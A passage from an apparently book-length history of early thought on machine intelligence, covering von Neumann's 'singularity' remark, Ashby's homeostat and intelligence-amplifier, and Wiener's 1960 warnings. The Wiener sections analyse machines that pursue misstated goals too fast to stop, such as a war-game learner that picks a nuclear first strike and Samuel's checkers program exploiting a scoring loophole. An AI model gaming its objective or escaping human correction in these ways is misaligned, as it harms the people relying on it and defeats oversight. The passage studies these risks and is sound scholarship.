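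Von Neumann's argument about enforcement is strong, but it proves less than he suggested. States can sometimes agree on a limited restriction without settling all their disputes, and a few years' delay may be worthwhile if people use the time well. He did consider delay, but said that in this case the separation of useful from harmful techniques would have to last.

Von Neumann would have preferred an end to war, but doubted that people's revulsion against it would survive a serious crisis. The alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", with no complete recipe in advance. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure", but also that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble".

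Both the essay and Ulam's sentence concern accelerating technology and the end of a familiar way of life. In the essay, von Neumann also said that nobody could tell when or how the crisis would end or what would follow. By "singularity" he therefore probably meant something like this crisis, in which technology outgrows the institutions that had contained it. This is uncertain because Ulam did not date the conversation, and he may have been recalling something closer to simple dread of war. According to the obituary, von Neumann thought a calamity soon after the Second World War was extremely likely, but "fortunately" he was wrong.

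### Did he have thinking machines in mind?

Von Neumann discussed computers in the Fortune essay under the heading of automation. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that performed many millions of planned actions a second and made only a few errors a day or week. He had no doubt that such machines would help to control factories and to plan logistics and whole economies. He called progress in control and communication "explosive".

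But these machines carry out plans that people have made. They do not learn, set goals or design other machines. Von Neumann had spent years on the theory of machines that build machines and was soon to start his book comparing computers with brains, so he could easily have brought either subject into an essay on the technologies that might overwhelm mankind. He listed "patience, flexibility, intelligence" as the human qualities that the crisis required, but gave no hint that machines might soon rival people in intelligence.

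He also knew how fast computers were improving. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a talk from about the same time, he said that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which would make a thousandfold increase in ten years. In 1949 he had credited the brain with a 200-fold advantage over machines, which at this rate would have disappeared in under eight years. Von Neumann could have used these figures to predict when machines would overtake the brain, but he went on to talk about firing tables and missile guidance. He apparently did not think that raw capacity justified such a prediction.

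Ulam did not say that the conversation was about machines that outthink people, which also suggests that it was not. His obituary of von Neumann discusses the theory of automata and von Neumann's interest in the nervous system, but several pages away from the singularity. In 1974 Ulam counted the speculations on automata and the brain among the most important things von Neumann had done, so he would have had good reason to mention such machines if the conversation had been about them.

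Vernor Vinge did most to give "singularity" its present meaning. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he introduced the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

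This caveat deserves some weight, because Vinge would have gained from claiming such a distinguished forerunner without reservation. He was less careful about the word "singularity", writing that von Neumann "even uses the term", though Ulam had not attributed the word to him. "Normal progress" may also be too mild for a process after which human affairs could not continue as before. Still, von Neumann's argument depends on human reaction times continuing to set the pace, so that faster technology spreads outwards until it reaches the limits of the planet, while Vinge's depends on minds that no longer think at a human pace.

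### How the paraphrase became a quotation

Many later writers quoted the sentence without the caveat. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) put the words in quotation marks and wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" them. He left out the opening, which mentions a conversation, and replaced "and changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis. The shortened quotation looks like a statement by von Neumann about technology alone.

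Kurzweil then credited von Neumann with two observations, acceleration and singularity, and explained the first as the idea that progress is exponential. But the sentence mentions only acceleration, which need not be exponential. A falling stone accelerates, for example, but the distance it covers grows with the square of the time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. Kurzweil also read the singularity as the stage at which exponential growth turns explosive. He had acknowledged a few lines earlier that growth rates would remain finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective", so his Singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

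Kurzweil's shortened version seems to have spread. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* on the singularity, a short explainer from the German computer weekly, cuts the quotation in the same place and hyphenates "ever-accelerating", as Kurzweil did and Ulam did not. It dates the words to "a 1958 conversation", when von Neumann was already dead. A Forbes article by Rob Toews quoted more of the text but made a similar mistake. Smith's *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* pointed out that Toews listed the words as von Neumann's from 1958, although Ulam had written them as a paraphrase. Someone had also removed "which" and changed "gives" to "give" in this version, turning part of Ulam's description of a conversation into a complete sentence that a person might have spoken.

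Other writers have added details that are not in Ulam's obituary. An archived encyclopedia article from 2014, *Technological singularity*, stated that von Neumann coined the term and "spoke of" these things in the mid-1950s, a date Ulam never gave. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* says he "warned of" the singularity and was the first to speak of "a looming event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. The black hole comparison appears in Kurzweil's book but not in Ulam's obituary, and physicists did not take up the name "black hole" until the late 1960s. "Warned" is also a guess, because Ulam did not record whether the speakers found the prospect alarming, exciting or just interesting.

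The physics blog Backreaction (2014) used Ulam's sentence to argue that von Neumann, rather than Vinge as commonly believed, first used the word in this way. The date is right, but the evidence does not establish that the word was von Neumann's. It supports only the more careful statement by the economist John Quiggin that the term "apparently arose in discussions" between Ulam and von Neumann. That statement comes from his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026).

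### Other sayings

Several other remarks about intelligent machines are attributed to von Neumann, some more reliably than others. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in his textbook *Probability Theory*, published posthumously in 2003, recalled hearing von Neumann speak on computers at Princeton in 1948. Someone in the audience objected that a mere machine could not really think. Von Neumann answered that if the questioner told him precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did just that.

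Jaynes was there, but decades passed before the story reached print, so the exact wording is uncertain. The substance is plausible because von Neumann made the same point in his Hixon lecture that year. People who quote the reply as a boast tend to overlook the word "precisely". The reply supports only the claim that machines can match humans at abilities someone can specify, and it does not address machines surpassing humans.

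In an unpublished memoir quoted by the historian George Dyson in *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), von Neumann's second wife, Klára, described a night in 1945 when he came home exhausted from Los Alamos, slept for many hours, and then talked anxiously about the future. She remembered him saying that he and his colleagues were creating a monster that would change history, provided there was any history left. He was talking about the atomic bomb, though out of context the remark can sound as if it were about artificial intelligence. He then turned to computing machines, which he expected to become indispensable, and worried whether people could keep up with what they created. She wrote this years later and cannot have remembered a long speech word for word. Her account of his worry matches the Fortune essay, so it is useful further evidence of his mood, but not of any belief in superior machines.

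Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC* (2023) is a novel in which people who knew von Neumann take turns describing him in words Labatut wrote for them. Near the end of his life, the fictional von Neumann is asked what it would take for a machine to think like a human being. He whispers that it would have to grow rather than be built, master language, and play like a child. Readers can easily mistake this passage for testimony, but a novel is not evidence of what von Neumann said. The advice is also much closer to Turing's plan for a child machine than to anything in von Neumann's lectures.

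## Can a machine be cleverer than its designer?

W. Ross Ashby asked more directly than Turing or von Neumann whether a machine could be cleverer than the person who designed it. He thought it could, and by 1956 he claimed that people could start building one at once. His argument began with a much simpler device, which could only keep four needles near the middle of their scales.

### The homeostat

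Ashby kept a journal of his ideas about the brain from 1928 until his death, filling 25 volumes. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, dates the journal's first entry on the machine Ashby called the homeostat to 19 November 1946. Ashby built it from military surplus parts and had it working in 1948.

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a vane that moved back and forth in a trough of water. The vane's position set the current that its unit sent to the others, which was zero when the vane was in the middle. Pushing one vane therefore moved the other three, and their movements acted back on the first. Depending on how the units were connected, the disturbance either died away or grew until the vanes reached the limits of their travel.

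The homeostat could also change its own connections. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which gave it different electrical values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When a needle strayed too far from the centre, a relay moved the switch to its next position. If the needle still did not settle, the switch moved again. The switches stopped once all four needles stayed near the centre. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The website Strix Research gives this figure in its retelling of Ashby's account, but Ashby himself wrote of "about 300,000".

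The machine therefore had a second feedback loop, which took over when the first one failed. An automatic gun-aimer that corrected its aim by 2.5 times the error would overshoot by more each time. If it worked like a homeostat, the growing error would trip a switch that replaced 2.5 with one random number after another until the barrel settled. Ashby called this ability ultrastability. Haug reports that Wiener described it as "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

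At one combination a second, searching all 390,625 would take four and a half days. The homeostat could finish much sooner if many of the combinations worked. Ashby had considered a similar problem in 1942: how a brain could ever get a million nerve cells properly adjusted. According to the journal summaries on ashby.info, a website about his life and work, he answered that there is usually no single right solution, and that any arrangement will do if it gives equilibrium where we want it.

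Ashby thought that brains learn in a similar way. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gives the example of a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, dab at it or walk almost into it, but it ends up sitting where it is warm and does not get burned. On Ashby's theory, the kitten's brain changes its connections when things go badly and leaves them alone when things go well, so successful behaviour survives by a kind of natural selection.

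The builder of an ordinary machine chooses all its connections. Ashby gave the homeostat only a random collection of connections and a test for success, and the machine used the test to select among them. A bystander could change the settings at will, and the homeostat would search for a combination that Ashby had never worked out.

Ashby was unsure whether this meant the machine did more than he had put into it. In December 1947 he wrote that an "intelligent" machine must adjust more quantities than its design specifies, and that it was not clear whether his own passed this test. In his journal he later tried to compare how much selecting the homeostat did with how much had gone into its design. In January 1952 he thought it did less, so it did not amplify his own efforts. He wrote the same in November 1953, but three months later he wrote that it did amplify them.

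Ashby presented the homeostat at the Macy conference of March 1952. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had helped von Neumann build a computer at Princeton, asked how finding an equilibrium at random was comparable to learning. Ashby replied that he did not think it mattered. But Bigelow had a point. A machine that tries every combination on a safe would find a number its builder did not know, but this would not make it cleverer than its builder. The homeostat also kept no record of the settings that had worked before, so it had to search again if an old problem came back.

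Publicity about the homeostat was less cautious. For a short time in the 1940s, Haug writes, popular magazines and radio shows featured it as an "artificial brain", and Ashby pasted the newspaper clippings into his journal. He was partly responsible, because he had set out to interest the public even though he disliked attention. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists an article called "The Electronic Brain" that Ashby wrote for the magazine *Radio Electronics* in March 1949. Yet in November 1947 he had told himself in his journal that "every vestige of claim and boast must be eliminated". The word "brain" overstated what the homeostat did, which was to balance four needles, and the publicity is no evidence that Ashby thought the machine itself could outdo people.

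### Outplaying the designer at chess

At the same Macy conference, Ashby gave a short talk on a mechanical chess player, and that year he also published a paper called "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" His chess player could not calculate to the end of the game, so it would have to judge positions. To outplay its designer, it would have to form better criteria for judging them than the designer could give it. Ashby excluded machines that won by calculation alone, since a designer who can see three moves ahead could easily build a machine that sees four and would beat him.

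According to an old argument, a machine cannot be cleverer than its designer because it contains only what the designer put there. Conant (1981), in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of Ashby's papers, connected this with the Argument from Design for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. In his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Conant summarised Ashby's reply that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer supplied if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. On this view, the machine's true designer is the combination of the person who built it and the environment it learned from.

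Ashby worked towards this answer in his journal. In November 1951 he sketched a design for a chess-playing machine, and in December he wrote that cleverness might be only what is left "after the elimination of nonsense". The entry for 9 February 1952, a month before the conference, reads "Cleverness, by Selection out of Thermal Noise". Thermal noise is the random jitter of electrons in any circuit. In Ashby's scheme, a random source like this would supply ways of playing, which would be kept or discarded according to their results.

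Suppose a machine judges chess positions by adding up points, with 5 for a rook and 3 for a bishop. A random source changes one of these numbers, and the machine plays a batch of games against a copy that uses the old number. If it wins more often than the copy, it keeps the new number. After many rounds, its numbers may be better than any its designer could have chosen. The designer needs to know only the rules of chess, including what counts as a win. The method takes advantage of the fact that it is much easier to recognise a checkmate than to say which of two quiet positions is better.

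Each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and so provides at most about 1.6 binary digits of information. A thousand games could therefore give the machine up to about 1,600 digits that its designer did not supply. In practice it would learn more slowly, because luck makes small improvements hard to detect. If a change raises the machine's success rate from 50 to 55 per cent, it takes about 400 games to distinguish the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence. Testing a thousand changes this carefully would take 400,000 games. Ashby also saw a danger in rejecting moves too readily, and wrote in December 1951 that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much".

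Ashby was right that a program could outplay its designer. Within a few years Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play better than Samuel did. Conant wrote that computers outplaying their programmers was by then a historical fact, and that a program had just beaten the world backgammon champion. Some of these programs may have won by calculation, which Ashby had excluded.

A critic could still say that the machine never exceeds the designer and the environment combined, but the same is true of a pupil who overtakes a teacher.

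### How to amplify intelligence

*Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) extended the argument from chess to problems that nobody can solve. Ashby wrote that people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding and that it was getting out of hand. He did not expect a cleverer leader to help, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He suggested that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but that the real advance came when James Watt's steam engine tapped a source of power other than human muscle.

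Ashby argued that answers are easy to produce, since any long enough random sequence contains all of them. A child who doodles might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by chance. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each is chosen from 50 possibilities, it can be coded in about 73 binary digits. Ashby imagined reading the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as such digits, and calculated that the molecules in every cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

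But the child would just as readily write that the sum is 2. After learning some mathematics, the child writes fewer equations, leaving out the false ones. Ashby concluded that we admire geniuses for how many ideas they have, when we should admire how well they choose among them. He had written in his journal in October 1952 that "the essence of intelligence is selection."

If this is right, a device that amplifies selection amplifies intelligence. Ashby expected critics to object that such a device could select only what its designer had built it to select. He answered that a medieval engineer might have said just as confidently that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker can keep a factory running by shovelling coal. This does not violate conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy stored in the coal.

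Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. In another of Ashby's examples, a man who knows two plumbers decides to telephone one of them, Green, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. The secretary selects the same plumber, but from a much larger set.

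Ashby's intelligence amplifier would work like a large homeostat connected to a country's economy. People would first state what they wanted, which in his example was fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would send random changes into the economy while these conditions were unmet, and block the source of the changes when they were met. The economy and the machine could therefore come to rest together only in a state that was stable for the economy and met the conditions.

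Ashby gave a short proof that if this process settles, it settles in a state that meets the conditions. The proof does not guarantee that the process will settle, or settle within a human lifetime. He saw that time was the most serious objection and devoted the second half of the paper to it.

### A thousand switches

Ashby's first example of the difficulty contains a mistake. He imagined a chess position with ten men on each side and about six possible moves for each man. He calculated that a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves. This figure comes from multiplying the choices of all ten men at every turn, as if they all moved at once. A player moves only one man at a time, so there are about 60 choices a turn and 60⁴, or 13 million, possibilities over two moves by each side, which the machine could examine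 in 13 seconds. The general difficulty is still real, since examining ten moves by each side would take the same machine about 10²² years.

As with the blanks in Turing's table of rules, the time a search takes depends mainly on whether the machine can solve the problem in parts. Suppose it has to set 1,000 two-way switches correctly and makes one random try a second. If it learns only whether all 1,000 are right, it needs about 10³⁰¹ seconds on average. If it can test one switch at a time, it needs about 2,000 seconds. If it can test all the switches at once and keep the right ones, about 500 are still wrong after the first try and 250 after the second, and it finishes in about 11 seconds.

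Ashby's example had 1,000 components with 100 possible values each. He gave the first two figures in the last column below, and the third is calculated the same way.

| How the machine searches | Tries for 1,000 two-way switches | Tries for 1,000 components with 100 values each |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with one verdict on the whole | 10³⁰¹ | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| One after another | 2,000 (33 minutes) | 100,000 (just over a day) |
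| All together, with the right ones kept | 11 (11 seconds) | 745 (12 minutes) |

A faster machine would hardly help with the first method. Ashby pointed out that even a device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would remove only 12 zeros from a number with 2,000 of them.

The two fast methods work only if the right position of each switch does not depend on the positions of the others. Ashby had described cases where it does. In *Design for a Brain* he wrote that no movement of the tongue is right or wrong by itself when we chew, because a movement that is safe while the teeth are parting may be harmful while they are closing. An economy seems similar. The right amount to invest in heavy industry, for instance, presumably depends on wages and fuel supplies.

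Ashby replied that many large systems divide into parts for a time. When some quantities stay constant, they separate the others, and the machine can work on a series of smaller, temporary problems. He thought this was common in economies, but he conceded that nobody had adequately explored the question and offered no economic data. His claim that the amplifier might be practical depends heavily on this guess.

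The machine must also be able to tell which parts are right. Each dial on a 1,000-dial combination lock has its own right number, but the lock opens only when all of them are correct, so there is no way to tell whether any one dial is right before then. Turing's child machine faced a milder form of this problem whenever it made a mistake. Ashby looked for a general way to direct corrections to the parts that needed them, and in August 1953 he concluded that there was none, because every problem had its own best method and "finding the optimum is a part of the problem".

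Ashby described other ways to shorten a search. The machine could experiment on a model, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper. A search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The machine could also use knowledge from similar problems, or exploit continuity. When small changes usually have small effects, one can often move steadily towards a better answer. Chess lacks this continuity, since moving a rook one square can transform a game, so Ashby thought it a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

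Continuity turned out to be especially important. Engineers now train neural networks by calculating how a slight change to each adjustable number would affect the error, so they can correct billions of them at once. This gives each number its own correction even though the numbers depend on one another, which a purely random search could not do.

### Information and goals

Ashby's secretary could pick one number out of 50,000 only because she had a directory; without it, she would have been guessing. She drew on the directory as a stoker draws on coal, and Ashby increasingly stressed that every selector needs such a supply. In January 1955 he wrote in his journal that "briefing a deputy calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself". By that reasoning, a few words are not enough to delegate a hard choice unless the deputy can also learn from somewhere else.

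In his 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby generalized this limit. He argued that people and machines can select better than chance only by using information they have received and processed. We can make machines as intelligent as we like, he wrote, but not beyond their capacity to take in and process information.

The switches illustrate this limit. To find 1,000 right positions, a machine needs at least 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A single verdict on all the switches together is almost certain to be "no", so it provides almost no information. Testing the switches side by side is faster because each try provides far more information. The machine gets 1,000 useful answers on the first try and about 2,000 by the time it finishes.

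Ashby's law of requisite variety, as quoted by the Cybernetics Society, sets a related limit on control: "only variety can destroy variety". If eight disturbances each need a different response and a regulator has only four, it cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than two. In late 1953 Ashby wrote that an organism can control an environment of its own size, as measured by the information it can handle, "but not more". By this standard, a machine that managed a whole economy would have to be enormous. Ashby did not estimate its size in the 1956 paper.

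People must also give the amplifier its goal, which is its only standard of success. A government that conscripted everyone without a job and imposed a permanent curfew might satisfy all three of Ashby's conditions, and the machine would then stop searching. People could exclude this result by adding conditions, but only ones they had thought of. The search could also do harm before it ended, since the random changes would affect real people unless the machine worked on a model. Ashby wrote that once the designer had connected the machine to the economy, the process would continue automatically as far as the designer was concerned. He did not discuss how people might stop it or change the goal.

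### A rival or an aid?

Ashby claimed that machines could surpass people at solving problems. In the 1956 paper he described a system whose intelligence "exceeds that of its designer" and said its construction could start that day. He went further in his journal in August 1953, writing that it was now possible to build a machine "of more than human intelligence". But he set no date for a working amplifier, said there was a long way to go, and ended the paper by saying only that success was "not impossible". He welcomed the prospect because he thought society's problems were urgent.

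The word "amplifier", however, suggests an aid. A report in *TIME*'s Science section compared the device to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscle power. Like the driver, people using Ashby's machine would choose its goal. But a driver can see where the bulldozer is going, whereas the amplifier would choose the means and would be most useful on problems too hard for people to check its choices in advance. It could therefore aid people and still leave them with little control over how it achieved their goal. They could see afterwards whether unemployment had fallen, but they might not understand what else had changed or why.

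Ashby's most extravagant figure, an IQ of a million, came from an analogy. He estimated that a modern workman had a thousand horsepower at his command but could supply only about a tenth of one horsepower with his own muscles, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Multiplying an average IQ of 100 by the same ratio gives a million. But the test Ashby cited scores adults by comparing them with others of their age. Unlike horsepower, IQ does not measure an amount, so a score of 200 does not mean twice as much intelligence as 100, and a score of a million is meaningless.

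The idea was already in Ashby's journal, whose index lists a "Million I.Q. engine" on page 4276. The University of Illinois Library's *The Cybernetics Thought Collective (Digital Surrogates)* dates that volume to July to December 1952, and the summaries of nearby pages are from mid-December. The summary for two pages later reads "Power and I.Q. have many similar properties". About a week after that, Ashby decided that a selection-amplifier "in the multiplying sense, is not wanted; but a selection-supplementer is". He still used the figure of a million in the published paper.

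## What did Wiener fear, if not superior minds?

Norbert Wiener feared that people would hand decisions over to machines that worked too fast to supervise and carried out their instructions too literally. Unlike Ashby, he did not think anyone could soon build a machine more intelligent than a person, but he argued that even a fairly stupid one could do great harm if nobody understood what it was doing in time to stop it.

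### From jobs to learning machines

Wiener's early worries were largely about work. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he compared automation with the first industrial revolution, which had reduced the value of the human arm because people could not compete with machinery at heavy labour. He expected automation to do the same to the human brain, at least for routine decisions. In 1949, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, an editor at The New York Times asked him to write about "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". His second draft survives. His book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discussed the ethical and social consequences of cybernetics.

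Wiener was still fairly calm a little later, in a paper on the future of automatic machinery. Arthur Samuel, an engineer who had worked at IBM, drafted comments on the paper almost thirty years later and dated it to 1952. Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener as saying that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener added that if people put man before his means of production, the machine age might be a time of great prosperity and culture. Samuel attributed this calm to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited because their parts were so much bulkier than the brain's.

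Wiener was much more worried in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which he gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May. His main example was Samuel's program, which learned to play checkers.

### The checkers player

Samuel described the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* in 1959. It looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty when pieces were about to be captured. It scored each resulting position and assumed its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of measurements, such as how many more pieces the program had than its opponent and how freely its pieces could move.

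Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In one, the program stored positions along with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and found a stored position whose score came from a three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played very good openings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice".

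The other method changed the weights in the score. Samuel made the program play both sides, as two players he called Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier estimate of the game with a new one that took later moves into account, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer together. Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could not improve a poor set of weights. Alpha could also swap measurements, using 16 at a time from a list of 38.

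Alpha played extremely badly in the first seven games. During games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs tried the program and found it tricky but beatable. By the end of the 28-game series it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one.

Samuel wrote that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. Wiener gave the time as 10 to 20 hours. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that after a day or so of preparation the machine beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period, but that Samuel was no expert and could win again after a little more instruction and practice. The program did once beat one of America's best players, but Samuel wrote in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers.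 II*, that even a greatly improved version could not outplay the masters.

### The argument of 1960

Many people still held the old view that a machine contains only what its makers put there. They concluded that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and they laughed at Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Wiener thought they were wrong, for reasons that one can set out in four steps:

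1. A machine that learns can overcome some of its designer's limitations.
2. It can act faster than people can understand and criticise what it is doing.
3. It pursues the goal that people gave it, which may not be the goal they meant.
4. People may therefore fail to prevent a disaster even if the machine is less intelligent than they are.

The checkers program was good evidence that a machine can develop abilities its designer lacks, as Ashby had argued. Wiener went further and wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This was true of the checkers program only in that Samuel could not foresee its moves and, for a time, could not beat it. The program took about 30 seconds per move, and Samuel could change its settings by hand or return it to an earlier state. So it does not show that people can lose the power to stop a machine.

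Wiener's argument relied on the difference in speed between machines and people. He accepted that people might be able to understand any machine "sooner or later", but they might take longer to do so than the machine took to finish its task. If a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and its supervisor takes ten minutes to see that one of them was wrong, it will have made another 600,000 by then. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit a wall.

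Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, but Wiener explained that a switch might not be enough, because people also have to know when to use it. He compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they do not feel the position of their limbs. In another example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum production, and the owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Even a slow factory can cause this harm if news of the problem reaches its owner more slowly.

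Samuel had run into a small version of this problem. At one stage his program compared new scores with old ones calculated using different weights. The outdated scores made its learning unstable, which he likened to the oscillations that long delays cause in electrical feedback loops.

Wiener illustrated his point about goals with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Someone from his son's factory then comes to say that the machinery has killed the son, and offers the family £200 in sympathy. Wiener wrote in 1964 that such magic gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to be just as literal.

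The 1960 paper's best-known sentence combines the points about speed and goals. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine we cannot effectively stop once it has started, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, consider this an early statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of making the objectives of AI systems match human values. But they use an ellipsis in place of Wiener's explanation that the machine's action may be "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene. Without those words, the sentence seems to be mainly about choosing goals. For Wiener, a badly chosen goal was most dangerous when people could not notice and correct it in time, as they usually do in ordinary life.

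### A machine that wins a war game

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. He thought it quite likely that someone would use such a machine. In 1964 he wrote that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea, but this was only a suspicion.

The machine would have to train on war games, as officers do, because humanity would probably be gone before real nuclear wars gave it enough examples. Weapons also change so fast that the old examples would no longer apply. The people who set up the games would need a rule for deciding who had won.

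Suppose the rule awards ten points for each enemy city destroyed and deducts five for each city lost. Holding fire scores 0. A first strike that destroys 50 enemy cities and loses 40 of our own scores 500 − 200 = 300. A machine that learned by playing thousands of these games would come to choose the strike. It could do so without malfunctioning or wishing anyone harm, and it would win what Wiener called "a nominal victory on points" even if the nation did not survive.

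If the designers raised the penalty for a lost city to 20 points, the strike would score 500 − 800 = −300, and the machine would not launch it. But they can penalise only the losses they think of. If a strike also caused a famine that killed most of the survivors, the score would stay the same unless the designers had included famine in the game. Wiener stressed that nobody was an expert on nuclear war, because nobody had experienced one in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The designers would have to guess at the hunger, disease and demoralisation that might follow.

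He also doubted they would guess impartially. Wiener wrote that people who predicted the least damage could present themselves as patriots, while generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if everyone agreed that such a war made no sense. He expected these interests to lead many people "to forget to mention that the son should survive".

A commander with a day to consider the machine's advice might notice that it was absurd. If he had only minutes, or had connected the machine directly to the missiles, he probably could not stop it. In either case, the machine would not need to know anything about the world outside the game.

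### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in Science on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his central points. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by following the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

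The popular press took up the reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts say electronic brains are no threat to man's world. Samuel (1962) repeated in *Artificial Intelligence* that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener did not claim otherwise in his argument about speed and goals. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without wanting to. Samuel's objection has more force against another passage in the 1960 paper, where Wiener compared machines to slaves. He wrote that masters want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, although "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his Roman owner. This would be a difficulty for Good, who later made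 it a condition that his ultraintelligent machine be docile. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to expect a machine to have any. He could fairly conclude only that the more a machine works out for itself, the less its owner can specify or check.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in depends on what "put in" means. His program's moves all followed from its instructions, its settings and the games it had played. But Samuel had not foreseen the moves, just as someone can write down the rules of arithmetic without knowing every theorem that follows from them. Wiener made this point in 1964 when he wrote that a designer who had foreseen all of his machine's habits would have no trouble beating it.

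Samuel's own paper contains some of the best evidence for Wiener's point about goals. His checkers program used a scoring term that rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel noted that if someone reversed the sign of this term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would get better at it with practice. As Samuel said, the experimenter sets the task, but a single wrong sign would be enough to direct all the program's learning towards the wrong one.

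A footnote in the same paper describes a less obvious case. Alpha learned by making its estimates agree with later ones, so Samuel realised that it might settle on measurements unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so each estimate would match the next, and the program would meet its target without learning anything about checkers. Samuel prevented this by making the program always include its advantage in pieces in its estimates. He could do so because he saw the loophole and knew what good play required, whereas Wiener worried about tasks where nobody would know these things in advance.

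Samuel's reply therefore does not answer Wiener's argument about speed and misstated goals, and its phrase "subsidiary intentions" even helps explain that argument. The programmer of the war-game machine intends it to win, and from this the machine derives the intention to sacrifice 40 cities. No human ever had that intention, although it can be traced back to a human instruction.

Samuel's disagreement with Wiener was partly about blame. In 1981 Samuel complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings", and he called Wiener's later concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. The lack of a disaster by 1981 is some evidence that Wiener exaggerated the urgency, but it doesn't refute his argument, which was about what would happen if people gave fast learning machines control over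 something they could not undo. Wiener also blamed people. In the same comments, Samuel agreed with Wiener's earlier statement that machines embody our own stupidities, which is very close to Wiener's 1960 warning.

### Did Wiener expect machines to surpass people?

Wiener thought that machines could match or beat people at particular tasks. He reported his friends' forecast that computers would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but in 1960 he declined to make his own. His friends' forecast was good, as a machine first earned a master's rating in 1983, but they were wrong to expect that people would then lose interest in the game.

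Wiener was much more doubtful about machines matching human intelligence as a whole. In 1960 he could see no definite limit to the levels of learning that engineers might build into machines, but he thought that for a long time there would be "some level at which the brain is better". He thought the brain could handle vague ideas, such as those in poems and novels, that a computer would reject as formless. Like von Neumann, he was struck by how compact the brain is. In 1964 he estimated that a computer with a transistor for each nerve cell would fill a sphere about thirty feet across.

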